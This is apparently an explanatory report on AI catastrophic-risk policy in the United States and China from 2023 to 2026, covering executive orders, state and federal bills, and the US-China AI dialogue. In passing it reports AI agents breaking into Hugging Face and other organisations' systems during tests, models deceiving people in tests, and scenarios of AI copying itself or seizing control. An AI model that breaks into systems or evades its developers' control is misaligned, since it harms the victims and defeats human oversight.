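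To learn about these models, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that gives presidents power over industry for the sake of national defence. Any company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications) had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the protection of the weights and the results of safety tests. For models that learned mainly from biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Engineers estimate the computing in a training run with a simple formula:

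operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes just over 10²⁶ operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, at about a fifth of that, so the rule probably covered no model then in use. The amount of computing is a crude measure of danger, because better methods achieve the same ability with less of it. But a company knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, when there is no model to test.

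Harris announced an American AI Safety Institute on November 1, while in Britain for the summit. It belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and does not regulate companies. Congress allotted it about $10 million for its first year, far less than the £100 million that British ministers had given their taskforce. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let NIST test major new models before and after release. The agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress.

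The order would last only if the next president kept it. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the required reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the regulation when Biden left office.

### Repeal and a new name

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, in a single document that cancelled dozens of Biden's measures. Republicans had promised the repeal in their platform six months earlier, accusing Biden of imposing left-wing ideas on AI, so the decision was not based on how the reporting rule had worked. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, another law firm's commentary, interprets the repeal as a sign that Trump wanted lighter regulation.

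His administration gave three main reasons. The first was competition with China. The government's website for *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* describes a race for "global dominance" in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. The second was economic growth, which officials thought regulation would slow. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* traces this concern through the July 2025 action plan, whose stated aims included removing "red tape and onerous regulation". The third was distrust of the people who wrote the rules. That month Trump also signed an order against "woke AI" in government, and many of his supporters saw talk of AI safety as cover for political censorship.

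The repeal ended less than it seemed to. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre kept its testing agreements and concentrated on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and foreign models. Britain had dropped "safety" from its own institute's name four months earlier. The Congressional Research Service sees a shift in the United States from safety, in the sense of making AI follow human values, to security against outside threats such as cyberattacks.

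The reporting duty ended in January 2025. After that, the federal government could examine a new model only if its developer agreed, and it had no routine way to learn that a company was training one.

### Three states fill the gap

State legislators adopted much of Biden's approach. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that went further and would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a milder bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns. In an open letter of June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had asked for a protected right to warn the public.

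New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois added compulsory safety audits. California and New York both adopted the threshold of 10²⁶ operations from Biden's order, which is no longer in force.

The White House regarded these laws as an obstacle. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and in December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and all three remain law. They leave some large gaps, since no state can test a model against classified knowledge of weapons and none of the three laws puts a federal agency in charge of an emergency.

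### The order of June 2026

A new model, rather than a disaster, prompted Trump to return to the subject. In April 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*, Anthropic announced that it would give selected partners early access to Mythos so they could harden their systems before the technology became more widely available. By then, models could find old, overlooked flaws in important software, and whoever found them first could repair or exploit them.

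In late May the White House invited AI executives to the Oval Office to watch Trump sign an order on AI models, but he called the ceremony off. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes the cancellation to overnight pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said publicly that he disliked parts of it and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. On June 2 he signed a similar order. The most significant change was to cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Industry representatives had complained that the longer period would delay their products.

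Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs several agencies to design a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency, a military intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing.

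Biden's definition of a dangerous model covered biological weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks, while Trump's test covers only cyberattacks. Trump also replaced mandatory reporting with voluntary participation. The Congressional Research Service warned that this approach leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the NSA defines covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. Trump's order provided no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically asked Congress to fund the new clearinghouse it leads for software flaws.

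Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objected mainly to the secrecy of the order's test. Classifying the test makes it harder for adversaries to learn which attacks the government can detect. But the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives government auditors no role, so outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA applies its threshold consistently or whether a company has avoided it by lobbying.

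### The summer's incidents

On July 16 Hugging Face disclosed that someone had broken into its systems. According to a technical report OpenAI published in August, the company concluded on July 20 that its agents, AI systems that act with little supervision, were probably responsible and had done it during a test. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had entered three organisations' systems without permission. In late September OpenAI said that agents had also probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported. OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier reassured governments about their models.

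Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, responded by opening an inquiry into OpenAI in September. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed at the end of the month that it was examining the industry, but Axios reported that the agency's work had begun before OpenAI's disclosure. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that on September 15 Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said he and Trump were summoning AI executives to the White House. Trump had called the issue a "hoax" on social media the day before.

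These incidents nearly fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, though the immediate victims were organisations, and most voters never felt their losses. Rob Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks the Hugging Face attacks and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, did more than anything else to build support in Congress. He advocates strict regulation and offers this as his judgement, but the timing is consistent with it. In September, Amodei also publicly called for the industry to slow down, so the effect of the break-ins is hard to separate from that of the warnings.

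The incidents seem to have made more legislators pay attention to the main proposals, but they did not create them. Trump signed his order six weeks before Hugging Face's disclosure. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, as Mollenkamp reported for Roll Call. The text of their shorter FRONTIER Act is dated July 22, two days after OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers. Obernolte and Trahan had therefore written most of their proposals before the problem became public, as Kingdon's account would predict.

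### The September accord

On September 29 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

- It will monitor its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team will check that this monitoring works and correct any faults.
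- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and oversee repairs.

The provision against break-ins shows how directly the summer's events shaped the text. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement sets up no common government-appointed auditor and specifies no single testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests. The companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, which may create a legal problem, since plaintiffs have already sued developers under competition law over an alleged agreement to slow AI down.

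The 2026 accord sets more expectations for companies' internal management than Biden's 2023 commitments did, because it includes auditors and boards, but it gives the government less to do. Crowell & Moring note that the accord treats legislation only as something that may make sense "over time". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

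On the same day, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, the White House announced. He gave officials 60 days to propose a legal definition. The change may confuse later debates. Scientists and legislators generally use "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than people, so a bill to ban superintelligence can now sound like a bill to ban AI.

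On October 4, Trump followed the accord with a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of them heads CAISI, which tests the models. They are to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and report within 120 days, by about February 1, 2027. Trump and Xi Jinping had also agreed in September to begin a dialogue on AI.

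### What voters were worried about

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. By Wiblin's count, they will have at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. He ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the result.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports the most quoted figure, from an exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres, taken together, a "crucial or major factor" in how they voted. This is poor evidence of concern about catastrophe because it combines two subjects. People who live near a data centre, a large building full of computers that train and run AI, may object to its use of land, water and a great deal of electricity without ever having thought about rogue AI. Voters also approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which are clearer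 evidence of what voters wanted, but only about the buildings.

Questions about speed have a similar weakness, because a parent worried about chatbots, a worker worried about losing their job and a scientist worried about extinction could all say that AI is developing too fast. In a September poll by AP and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Wiblin cites another survey in which 67% said AI is advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly.

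Wiblin also reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. The figures match a 2025 Gallup poll. Gallup asked about rules for "AI safety and data security" together, so many people who want their bank details protected would agree. The question is still more useful than one about speed alone, because it gives respondents a trade-off.

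Polls suggest that a large minority of Americans, and perhaps a majority, takes the possibility of an AI catastrophe seriously. A Reuters/Ipsos survey in May 2023 found that 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten civilisation. YouGov found in mid-2025 that 43% were very or somewhat concerned that it might cause the end of the human race. These surveys predate the incidents of 2026, and concern is easy to express to a pollster.

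Congress has moved faster on the electricity costs of data centres, a local and visible problem, than on catastrophic risk. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy and other federal permits that includes protection for households against these costs. The main bills on catastrophic risk had not left committee by then.

### Two bills

The FRONTIER Act would turn much of the state approach into federal law. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and impose heavier duties on richer developers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). All covered developers would have to report critical safety incidents and publicly describe each new model's abilities and risks. Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a risk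 plan and pay for an annual audit. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would need continuous assessment by an independent organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to notify the commerce secretary.

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or violent crime, or escape from human control. This threshold is much lower than the one in the 2022 act on global catastrophic risk, which concerns setbacks to human civilisation. Officials can therefore intervene long before a disaster becomes global, but a company can also comply fully without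 anyone having considered the worst outcomes.

The threshold for reporting incidents is even lower. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on an online forum, points out that three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident require no harm: theft of or tampering with model weights, loss of control, and deception of the developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under such a rule, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack to the government.

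The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets officials raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it. This is a flaw because, if better methods make a dangerous model possible with 10²⁵ operations, the law would not cover its developer until Congress amended it.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in late September. Their summary of the bill defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity". The bill starts from the view that nobody can yet build such systems safely. It would ban them permanently, pause other advanced AI until a new cabinet department had written safety rules, and seek international agreements to ban superintelligence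 everywhere.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the ban would cover "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify the system's own functions. Many existing models can deceive people in tests, so the ban's scope would depend largely on how the new department interpreted "ability". The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause. Unless the department made exceptions, that might prevent a company from correcting a dangerous fault.

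| | FRONTIER Act | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Pause: trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, adjusted yearly |
| Trigger for stopping work | The commerce secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk | The pause is automatic; the ban applies to superintelligence and its precursors |
| Main powers | Suspend or restrict a model for up to 90 days, renewable on a new finding | Approve systems before public release; supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of superintelligence |
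| Civil or corporate penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order | A "corporate death penalty" |
| Penalties for individuals | Up to 10 years in prison for wilfully breaking an emergency order | Up to 20 years in prison; a 10-year ban from the industry |

PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, a summary of the FRONTIER Act, reports the bill's prison term. An emergency order under the act would have limits that the Sanders-Casar pause lacks. A provisional order would expire after 45 days, and a developer could demand a hearing at which the secretary would have to justify the decision.

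The FRONTIER Act's most disputed clause would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. Trahan's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. It gives no time limit, although Roll Call described a three-year limit in September, as in the June draft. The sponsors argue that one national standard is better than fifty state ones. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, concedes that the earlier draft was heavily criticised for overriding the states. Some safety advocates oppose the clause because it would replace laws already in force with federal rules that a hostile administration could make weak. Groups that want Congress to act are also divided about a ban. The Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for something "more measured".

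### The argument against regulation

Opponents' strongest argument is that if the United States slows down alone, the danger remains, because a Chinese company may build the same system later. The United States may then have less influence over how anyone uses it. Johnson told reporters that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China". Trump takes the race more literally and told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins. On this view, a lead also gives Americans time and bargaining power that they would lose by stopping.

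Opponents also doubt that new powers are necessary. Trump said the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, and some evidence supports this. His June order directs prosecutors to use existing computer-crime laws, and the Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. Companies also know their systems better than officials do and have good commercial reasons to avoid a disaster. Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican who rejected the word "hoax", wanted the industry to design its own rules first and Congress then to enact some of them.

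Regulating AI also has drawbacks. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, warns that audits could expose trade secrets and private records. Rules designed for today's largest companies may protect them from competitors, and in 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear for that purpose. Delaying AI would also harm patients if it would otherwise have helped find a treatment sooner. Casar himself expects AI to lead to medical breakthroughs.

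Finally, many opponents think the forecasts of catastrophe are wrong. Johnson considers warnings of extinction overstated. Developers have trained models well beyond Biden's threshold without causing a catastrophe. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of one, and RAND declined to try in its federal assessment.

The argument about China is much stronger against a pause than against audits or incident reports, which would take up employees' time without stopping a training run. It also depends on preventing China from obtaining American models. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights, in which case faster American progress would also speed up China's. The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about more capable systems, but it is a fair objection to any law that treats a particular amount of computing as dangerous in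 itself.

Existing powers may burden companies more than a statute would. An administration that can make a company withdraw a model without a published standard can also use that power against companies that compete with its allies. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so it would protect developers as well as the public.

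### Congress in December 2026

On December 4, AP found no consensus on what a final law should contain. Members of Congress had not agreed whether to override state laws or whether to create a new Senate committee for AI. The leading ideas included federal safety standards, independent evaluation, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" that would let companies stop their own systems. The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties in November. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had a bill to require kill switches. Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control.

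All these bills will expire when the new Congress meets on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Obernolte will then be in the minority party. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, will be a new member of the House.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans to pass one. Overriding a veto from Trump would take two-thirds of each house, including about 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin expects that, at current levels of concern, a veto would block any strong bill. He sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection and tighter security for model weights. Nat Purser, of a research institute that supports compulsory audits, told AP she was more optimistic than a year earlier, partly because state laws put pressure on Congress.

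Supporters could also attach a measure to a bill that Trump would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill, which carried the catastrophic-risk act in 2022. Wiblin would most like to see funding for CAISI passed this way. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the June draft would also have written the centre into law. A larger budget would not give the centre power over companies, but regular funding has kept BARDA running, whereas the reporting duty in Biden's order ended when the presidency changed hands.

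## China and AI risk

The Chinese Communist Party included AI safety in a major policy decision in July 2024. In September 2025, Chinese officials published guidance that treats loss of human control over AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival. They did this without pressure from an election, a public inquiry or a hostile parliament. But China's binding rules on AI mostly concern what chatbots may say, so outsiders disagree about how much its leaders worry about catastrophe.

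### Who gets a hearing

Xi Jinping and the Politburo, a group of about two dozen Party leaders, set China's broad priorities. The larger Central Committee adopts them at meetings called plenums, and ministries then work out the details. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, has taken the lead in writing most AI rules. A standards committee, TC260, turns general rules into technical requirements.

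In a 2008 article in *Modern China*, the political scientist Wang Shaoguang described six ways issues reach the Chinese policy agenda. In one, "inside access", advisers close to the leadership propose an issue without trying to win public support. Concern about AI catastrophe seems to have reached the agenda mainly this way. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, has signed warnings about extreme AI risks with Yoshua Bengio. Yao has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Xi Jinping wrote to him in June 2024 to praise his work. Xue Lan, another signatory at Tsinghua, chairs an expert committee on AI governance that advises the government.

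Access to China's leaders does not imply their agreement. Xi's letter marked Yao's twenty years of teaching in China, so it is weak evidence that Xi shares his fears. The Economist reported in August 2024 that other insiders wanted faster progress, including the science minister, Yin Hejun, who argued that development was China's greatest source of security.

In Kingdon's terms, China's politics stream does not include elections. Policy windows tend to open when leaders draft a plenum decision or a five-year plan, so advisers can often anticipate them. However, if the leadership loses interest in an issue, no opposition party can take it up.

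### From one clause to a framework

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a phrase translated as "AI safety" may cover accidents, cyberattacks, leaked data or politically unwelcome speech.

The Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system of AI safety oversight in the decision it adopted at its Third Plenum on July 18, 2024. The call appears in a passage on public safety that also covers food, medicines and biological hazards. In a separate passage on culture and the internet, the Committee asked for better management of generative AI. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) interpreted the decision as proof that AI safety had risen rapidly up the Party's agenda. But AI safety oversight took up only one clause of the decision, which contains 300 reform measures to be completed by 2029, according to ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third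 Plenum*.

Such a clause still gives officials work to do. NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024) recounts that the day after the plenum, the Party group that leads the national legislature's standing committee met to study the decision and told the legislature's staff to advance its tasks. Party presses also published study guides for officials, including one from presses under the Party's propaganda and organization departments, according to Interpret: China's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*. The Economist quoted a study guide that told officials to abandon growth "that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety".

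In September 2024, TC260 published the first AI Safety Governance Framework, which is non-binding. The committee listed risks inside AI systems, such as biased training data, and risks from their use, such as fraud or help with making weapons. Among the ethical risks, it included a future AI that might acquire resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people.

AI entered China's national emergency planning in February 2025, when the Communist Party and the State Council, the country's cabinet, published a revised general plan for emergencies. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, pointed out in TIME that the plan lists AI risks alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. China has separate, detailed national plans for specific dangers such as earthquakes, but had published none for AI at that point.

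The Politburo holds regular study sessions, at which an expert lectures and Xi then speaks. AI was the subject on April 25, 2025. Most of Xi's published remarks were about chips, software and technological self-reliance. He also said that AI brought risks China had not met before, and called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He repeated that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable, but he had said the same at a similar session in 2018, so this is little evidence of a change. His call for early warning and emergency response was more specific, and used terms that Chinese officials also use in disaster planning.

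In September 2025, officials published the second version of the framework. It kept the scenario of an AI that seeks power and added a principle on preventing loss of control, including cases that could threaten human survival and development. Officials wanted people to make the final decisions and be able to intervene in a system's operation. They also warned that a fault in an open model could spread to every product built on it, and that criminals could adapt such models. This warning is awkward for China, whose companies release many of the leading open models.

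The framework remained voluntary, but in October 2025 the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law, adding a provision that the state will strengthen AI risk monitoring, assessment and safety oversight. The amendment, which took effect in January 2026, made AI risk part of national law but did not specify what developers must test or when they must stop.

### A network instead of an institute

The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's counterpart to the British and American institutes. Its founders presented it in Paris in February 2025, around the time of the AI summit there. Its Chinese name describes it as a research network and puts "development" before "safety". Members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research academy under the industry ministry.

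Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest found in a 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that the association's main job was to represent China in international discussions of AI safety, and that it did not yet appear to test frontier models itself. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, is a state body whose own staff test models.

A network can draw on respected scientists who already advise the government, and foreign researchers may find it easier to talk to a university than to a ministry. But some members also build models, so they would be judging their own work or their rivals'. Like the British institute, the association can't make a company hand over a model.

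Some members do run tests. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks. The laboratory then tested leading models for dangers that included biological misuse, deception and self-copying, and concluded that none had crossed its "red lines". China has people who can test for catastrophic risks, but the government has not publicly given any of them a standing role like the one Britain gave its institute.

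### Catastrophe, censorship or prestige

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Carnegie, argued in August 2024 that the views of China's elite on AI safety were changing quickly. He pointed to warnings from senior scientists and to the plenum decision, but left open how much policy would follow. Later texts support his argument, including TC260's second framework, which expanded on the first framework's discussion of machines seizing control.

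The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang is more sceptical, arguing in 2024 that China's AI laws offer the public little protection and mainly encourage the industry to grow, and that such leniency could lead to accidents or even disasters. Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then at the Center for a New American Security, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that China's record of mishandling crises made an AI disaster there more likely. The early weeks of Covid-19 lend their argument some support. After SARS, China had built a national system for reporting outbreaks directly to Beijing, yet local officials in Wuhan still withheld information.

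China's test requirements are the best evidence that content control comes first. A company must pass a safety assessment and register its chatbot before offering it to the Chinese public. Under a standard that TC260 issued in February 2024, the company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The list begins with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, followed by discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of privacy. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. The 31 risks do not include loss of control. TC260 mentioned deception, self-copying and biological weapons only in a general request that companies pay attention to them.

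China can therefore require a review of AI systems before release, which Britain cannot, but it uses this power mainly to control content. If officials decided to add tests of whether a system could help people develop weapons or escape human control, they could use the existing agency and procedure.

A third motive is international standing. China signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, and in July 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. In September 2026 foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the United Nations should be the "main channel" for governing AI, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). At the UN, China can appeal to many developing countries that distrust American technology companies. A government can want this influence and also fear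 an accident, so this motive does not refute Sheehan's reading.

Rules, tests and budgets would show more than further speeches.

| Evidence | What China has published | What would indicate concern about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules | Duties on content, labelling and registration; a general clause on AI risk | A duty to report loss of control, or a power to halt training |
| Test requirements | Questions mostly about prohibited content and personal rights | Compulsory tests for help with weapons, deception and self-copying |
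| Budgets | A state AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), but no total for safety testing | Regular money and staff for testing frontier models |

On this evidence, the Chinese state enforces content controls on AI but has so far mostly studied catastrophic risks. Its concern about those risks may still be sincere. Britain also has no binding law on frontier models, yet few people doubt that its AI Security Institute takes the danger seriously.

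The motives behind new rules can also be unclear. China has proposed export controls on AI tools that were trained with sensitive data and can be used for hacking, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Officials might want to keep dangerous tools from criminals, or valuable ones from the United States. The first explanation would be more convincing if they also restricted such tools inside China.

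### A dialogue with two names

Chinese and American officials had met once to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024, but held no second round before Joe Biden left office. Diplomats and security officials led that meeting, while trade negotiators started the new talks in September 2026. China's commerce ministry called them the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the talks.

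Xi then made a state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, said the two countries had agreed to start a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next round in November and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House described much the same terms but called the forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

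CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but Chinese officials kept calling the forum the China-US AI Dialogue. The disagreement has had little practical effect so far. It would matter more in a joint text, where a narrow reading of "super intelligence" could exclude today's models, which have already caused incidents.

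The incident channel is the most concrete part of the agreement. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked what would happen if American AI agents broke into sensitive Chinese infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. It is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that it had not ordered the attack. A trusted channel could help, but officials would first have to learn of the incident.

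In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo said each government needs a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. That rule would cover some break-ins but not every case of a model misbehaving in a laboratory. The United States has no general federal requirement for frontier AI developers to report incidents.

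Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks using AI, and says an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest September agreement may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

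Chinese state media had larger hopes for November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post from an account linked to the state broadcaster, declared that the "policy window" had opened. It set out three possible subjects:

- common definitions and grades of AI risk, including what counts as a serious loss of control;
- rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a country fails to do so;
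- a place for AI in wider international exchanges, with more countries taking part.

### Shenzhen and after

On November 10, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and Chinese ministries objected.

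Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for cooperation on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). According to the Chinese account of the meeting, there would be more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

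The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed, more specifically, that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This would go further than the understanding Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Without a text, it is unclear which military decisions the agreement covers or whether Xi understood it as Bessent did.

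United Daily News had reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place on November 27. On November 24, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. By early December, no one had publicly confirmed that the round had taken place, and neither government had published a definition of an incident or named the people who would answer the hotline.

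Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15, according to Sky News Arabia. The trade truce between their countries expires on January 10, 2027. The same officials handle the trade talks and the AI dialogue, so a dispute over chips or rare earths could interrupt the AI dialogue even if both governments still want a way to warn each other.

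## What persuades policymakers

National leaders have learned about catastrophic risks from books, advisers, disasters and test results, often from several at once, so the history of a policy seldom shows which of them changed anyone's mind. Experiments and surveys can isolate one influence at a time, but they measure much smaller outcomes than the passage of a law, such as whether a legislator's office opens a link.

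### Stories and facts by email

Schiff and Schiff's *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023) is the most direct test of what persuades policymakers. In late 2021, the two political scientists and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, randomly sending each office one of six messages. Some messages told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others gave neutral expert information with a fact sheet, and control messages gave only background on the think tank. Each of the three types had two versions, one about economic and technological competition and one about AI's ethical effects.

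Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether someone clicked through to the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended a webinar that December. Compared with the control group, engagement was 28% higher with expert information and 34% higher with a story. The difference between those two is too small to show that stories work better. The ethical and competitive versions did equally well, whatever the legislator's party. These results don't fit two assumptions advocates sometimes make, that a technical subject needs technical evidence and that politicians listen only to arguments about growth and China.

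A click is weak evidence of how a legislator would vote. It takes a second, commits the legislator to nothing and may come from an assistant, whereas a vote can offend a party leader or a local employer. The percentages are also relative. If 10 of every 100 offices had responded to the control message, a 34% increase would mean that 13 or 14 did. Because the emails were about competition and ethics, the experiment cannot show whether a story about human extinction would attract legislators or put them off.

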